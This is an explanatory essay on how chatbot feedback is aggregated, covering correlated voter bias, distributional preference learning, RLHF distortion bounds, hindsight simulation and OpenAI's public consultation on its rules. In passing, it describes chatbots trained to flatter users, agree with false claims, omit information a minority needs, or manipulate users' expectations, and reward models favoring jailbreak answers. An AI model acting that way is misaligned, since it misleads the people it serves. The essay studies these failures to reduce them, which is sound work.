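Many weak judges can replace a strong one. A majority vote of about 160 independent voters who are each right 55% of the time is as reliable as one pharmacist who is right 90% of the time, and the votes may cost the company nothing. But when voters are more often wrong than right, as they may be about a falsely reassuring medical answer, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

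The theorem also assumes that voters judge independently, which is hard to achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that voters who never influence each other can still make the same mistakes, because they share evidence, concepts and habits of thought. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) write that real voters "notoriously" violate the assumption. Visitors to a voting site choose alone, but if most of them like confident prose, a confident falsehood will mislead many of them.

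Suppose the more confident answer is correct on three-quarters of questions, and each voter picks it 60% of the time. Each voter is then right 60% of the time on those questions and 40% of the time on the rest. The average is still 55%, but extra voters now help much less.

| Number of voters | Chance majority is right, votes fully independent | Same, with a shared liking for confidence | Same, only questions where the confident answer is wrong |
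|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% | 40% |
| 101 | 84% | 74% | 2% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 75% | almost 0% |

When the confident answer is wrong, a single voter picks it 60% of the time, and a majority of 101 voters picks it 98% of the time. The company can't detect the error from the votes, because they split about 60 to 40 whether the confident answer is right or wrong. It may take the clear, stable majority as a sign that the answer is reliable.

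Dietrich and Spiekermann prove a more modest theorem for situations like this: large crowds still do better than small groups, but they remain fallible. In the example, even a billion voters would be right only 75% of the time. To do better, the company would have to find voters who don't share the bias or change what voters see, for instance by putting a fact-check beside each answer.

Experts can share a bias as well. If five pharmacists learned the same outdated guideline, they will probably all make the same mistake, and asking a sixth who learned it too won't help.

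The theorem applies only to questions that have a correct answer. Whether a reply should open with a joke may be purely a matter of taste. A vote can still show how many people want the joke, but the company has to decide what to do about those who don't.

### What a single score hides

A reward model deals with such disagreement by giving each answer one number. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when voters differ in ways the model can't see, standard preference learning ranks answers by their average chance of beating the alternatives, as a voting rule called the Borda count does. This ranking can differ greatly from one based on how much the answers benefit people.

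Their example is an imaginary chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. With some invented numbers, the effect of leaving that information out might look like this:

| | 80 high-income students | 20 low-income students |
|---|---|---|
| Change in benefit per student | +1 | −20 |
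| Total change | +80 | −400 |
| Votes to leave it out | 80 | 0 |

The shorter answer, which omits the grant, wins by 80 votes to 20, although the students lose 320 points of benefit overall. Training can then make the chatbot omit the grant almost every time. The four-to-one vote gives the shorter answer a reward advantage of about 1.4. Under the RLHF formula given earlier, with a β of 0.1 and a starting model equally likely to write either answer, the best-scoring chatbot would omit the grant about a million times for every time it mentioned it.

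Real voters are less consistent, so their votes carry some information about how strongly they feel. If students choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, a high-income student who gains 1 point votes to leave out the grant only 73% of the time, and the overall share voting to leave it out falls to 58.5%. But a low-income student can do no more than vote the other way every time. If their loss were 5 points instead of 20, the share would be 58.6%, so making the harm four times as large changes the vote by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

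A company could ask people to rate how much each answer would help them, since the average of honest ratings measures average benefit. But people use rating scales differently and can exaggerate. Annotators may also have a reason to misreport their preferences in pairwise votes, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. For example, someone who wants answer A to beat its closest rival, B, can vote for a bad answer over B to lower B's average.

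The researchers instead propose estimating a range of scores for each answer. A wide range signals to the developer that people disagree for a reason missing from the data. The college chatbot could then ask about family income before deciding what to mention. When the researchers tested the method on data that mixed judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, it detected the conflict between the two goals. Giving less credit to answers with uncertain scores also made the reward model much less likely to favor answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety rules.

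Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much benefit a method can lose in the worst case. They define distortion as the highest average benefit any chatbot could provide, divided by the average benefit of the one the method produces. Each user values an answer between 0 and 1, and k measures how consistently people choose the answer they value more. If each user makes only one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

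(k/2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

If k is 5, people choose an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 more than 99% of the time. The formula then gives about 2.5, which means that in the worst case even the best method would deliver only about 40% of the possible benefit, however many people voted. The proof uses an example in which a small minority badly needs one answer and a majority slightly prefers all the others. If the groups are the right size, every vote splits evenly, so nobody can tell from the votes which answer the minority needs.

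RLHF has a weaker guarantee. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, its distortion is at most the square of that number, about 6.4 here. With the penalty, the worst case grows exponentially with k. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative, matches the best possible guarantee. It is designed to find a chatbot that no other permitted chatbot would beat on average in head-to-head votes.

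Gölz and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Arena, where the top-ranked model could in theory be much less useful to the average user than another model on the list. These are worst cases, and nobody has shown that Arena or any released chatbot comes close to them. But they show that more votes of the same kind can't guarantee a good average result for users, even when every voter knows exactly what they want.

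### Dividing questions by type

One response is to give each kind of question to the people best able to answer it. Experts would check facts, users would choose the style, and firm rules would protect people outside the conversation. Nobody would have to vote on which answer is better overall.

Style can be hard to separate from substance. A useful test is whether a change would alter what a reader believes or does. By this test, removing a heading is usually a change of style, while removing "may" from "may be unsafe" is a change of substance. Applying the test requires evidence about readers, because even a sympathetic opening can make people trust the sentence after it.

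Companies already set different rules for when a model may lie. McMullan and Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, note that OpenAI's rules allow some white lies, while Anthropic's forbid almost all of them. Neither set of rules came out of a democratic process, and no independent body settles disputes about what they mean.

Governments could decide instead, but McMullan and Frazier argue that a US law dictating the values in these documents would probably violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. They expect courts to be more tolerant of practical rules, such as one requiring a chatbot to make clear that it isn't a licensed attorney. Governments could also require companies to publish their rules, or refuse to buy models whose rules they dislike, but none of these measures would settle questions of value such as whether a chatbot should tell a white lie.

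### Letting users set the tone but not the facts

A simpler division gives users control over how the chatbot speaks but not over the facts it gives. OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT come close to this, because personalization can override only the weakest defaults. Someone could ask for cheerful replies and still learn that ibuprofen can make lisinopril less effective.

Critics can call this paternalistic, because it limits what adults may ask of their own tool. The objection is weak when a chatbot corrects a mistake. The person with the headache wanted to know whether the drug was safe, so a true answer serves their purpose. The objection is stronger when someone knows what they are giving up. A patient with a serious illness may not want to hear the odds of survival, and a chatbot that states them anyway overrides a reasonable wish. It can leave the odds out at the patient's request without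 telling a lie.

OpenAI's examples of risky advice follow a similar principle. If someone on a video call asks whether they are chopping vegetables correctly, the chatbot should mention that their grip looks loose and suggest a video on handling knives. OpenAI considers it a violation to scold the person or only refer them to a professional.

OpenAI has been less permissive about erotica, where users aren't mistaken about any fact. Many users and developers asked for a "grown-up mode", and the company said it was exploring one, but its October 2025 rules still barred erotica in most contexts. It wanted to draw a hard line against harmful uses such as sexual deepfakes, which hurt people other than the user. Harm to others is a good reason to ban deepfakes, but a weaker one for refusing an adult an erotic story about invented characters.

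Meta's experiment with hearts showed that tone and facts are also hard to separate in training, so a company that offers a "warm" setting would need to check that the setting doesn't make the chatbot agree with more false claims.

### Asking again later

A company can still let users judge, but only after they know how things turned out. *RLHS* tests a quicker version called hindsight simulation. A person or a language model talks to the chatbot, makes a decision, sees a simulated outcome, and then rates the conversation. Before rating, the shopper would learn that the laptop can't run the game. The researchers trained several open-source models as consultants this way and compared the method with immediate feedback. They expected it to remove the incentive to manipulate people's expectations, because the rating no longer depends on what the user predicts will happen.

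Experts still have to check simulated outcomes. If the simulator omits the fact that ibuprofen can make lisinopril less effective, the simulated patient will recover and reward the false reassurance.

Collecting ratings after a real delay has a different weakness, because bad advice usually does no visible harm. Suppose false reassurance about ibuprofen injures one user in 100. A month later, the other 99 may still be grateful for it, though a pharmacist would have spotted the mistake on first reading. Delayed ratings are better at catching common problems, such as a travel plan that leaves too little time between trains.

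Delayed surveys can also count dependence as benefit. Some people defended GPT-4o long after they first used it, and a survey after six months would have recorded them as very satisfied. Delaying the survey would also still leave out people outside the conversation.

### Asking the public about the rules

A representative public could help write the rules that experts and companies apply, instead of rating finished answers. OpenAI tried a version of this in 2025. It recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four answers to each prompt, and explained their choices. They also scored the answers on prepared criteria and wrote criteria of their own.

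OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure probably overstates how popular the rules are. OpenAI acknowledges that the model doing the ranking was trained on human preference data, which likely affected how it read the Spec. Some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the rules. If the figure comes from comparing answers two at a time, a random ranking would agree half the time.

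OpenAI tried using both a language model and a human researcher to turn the disagreements into proposed rules. The model could process far more responses, but the researcher noticed things it missed, such as how people would want a chatbot to respond to an indirect sign of suicidal intent.

The resulting change was modest. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), the old rule allowed "general persuasive political content" that didn't exploit the characteristics of a person or group. The new wording allows political content for a broad audience and specifies that this applies to any topic, politician or party. OpenAI did not adopt two proposals that had considerable public support. It rejected more tailored political content because of the risk of mass manipulation, and postponed erotica for consenting adults until it had better safeguards.

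OpenAI chose the prompts, interpreted the answers and could reject any proposal, so it is hard to call this public control. The company also said it was less likely to adopt changes to its strictest rules, and it didn't ask participants afterward whether the proposals reflected their views. Participants had to read English, which excluded many people who use ChatGPT in other languages.

Giving participants the final decision would create a different problem, because they had judged each answer by their own preferences, without weighing one principle against another. A person can sensibly want a more persuasive political message for their own campaign and still oppose a rule that gives every campaign the same help. To learn which rule people would choose, OpenAI would have to explain the risks, let them hear from experts and each other, and ask about the rule itself.

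Even a well-informed public would disagree about some rules, and a majority vote would leave the minority with a chatbot it didn't choose. OpenAI suggests it could eventually offer several sets of defaults based on different values. Users could then choose among them, but the company would still have to decide which rules apply to every set.
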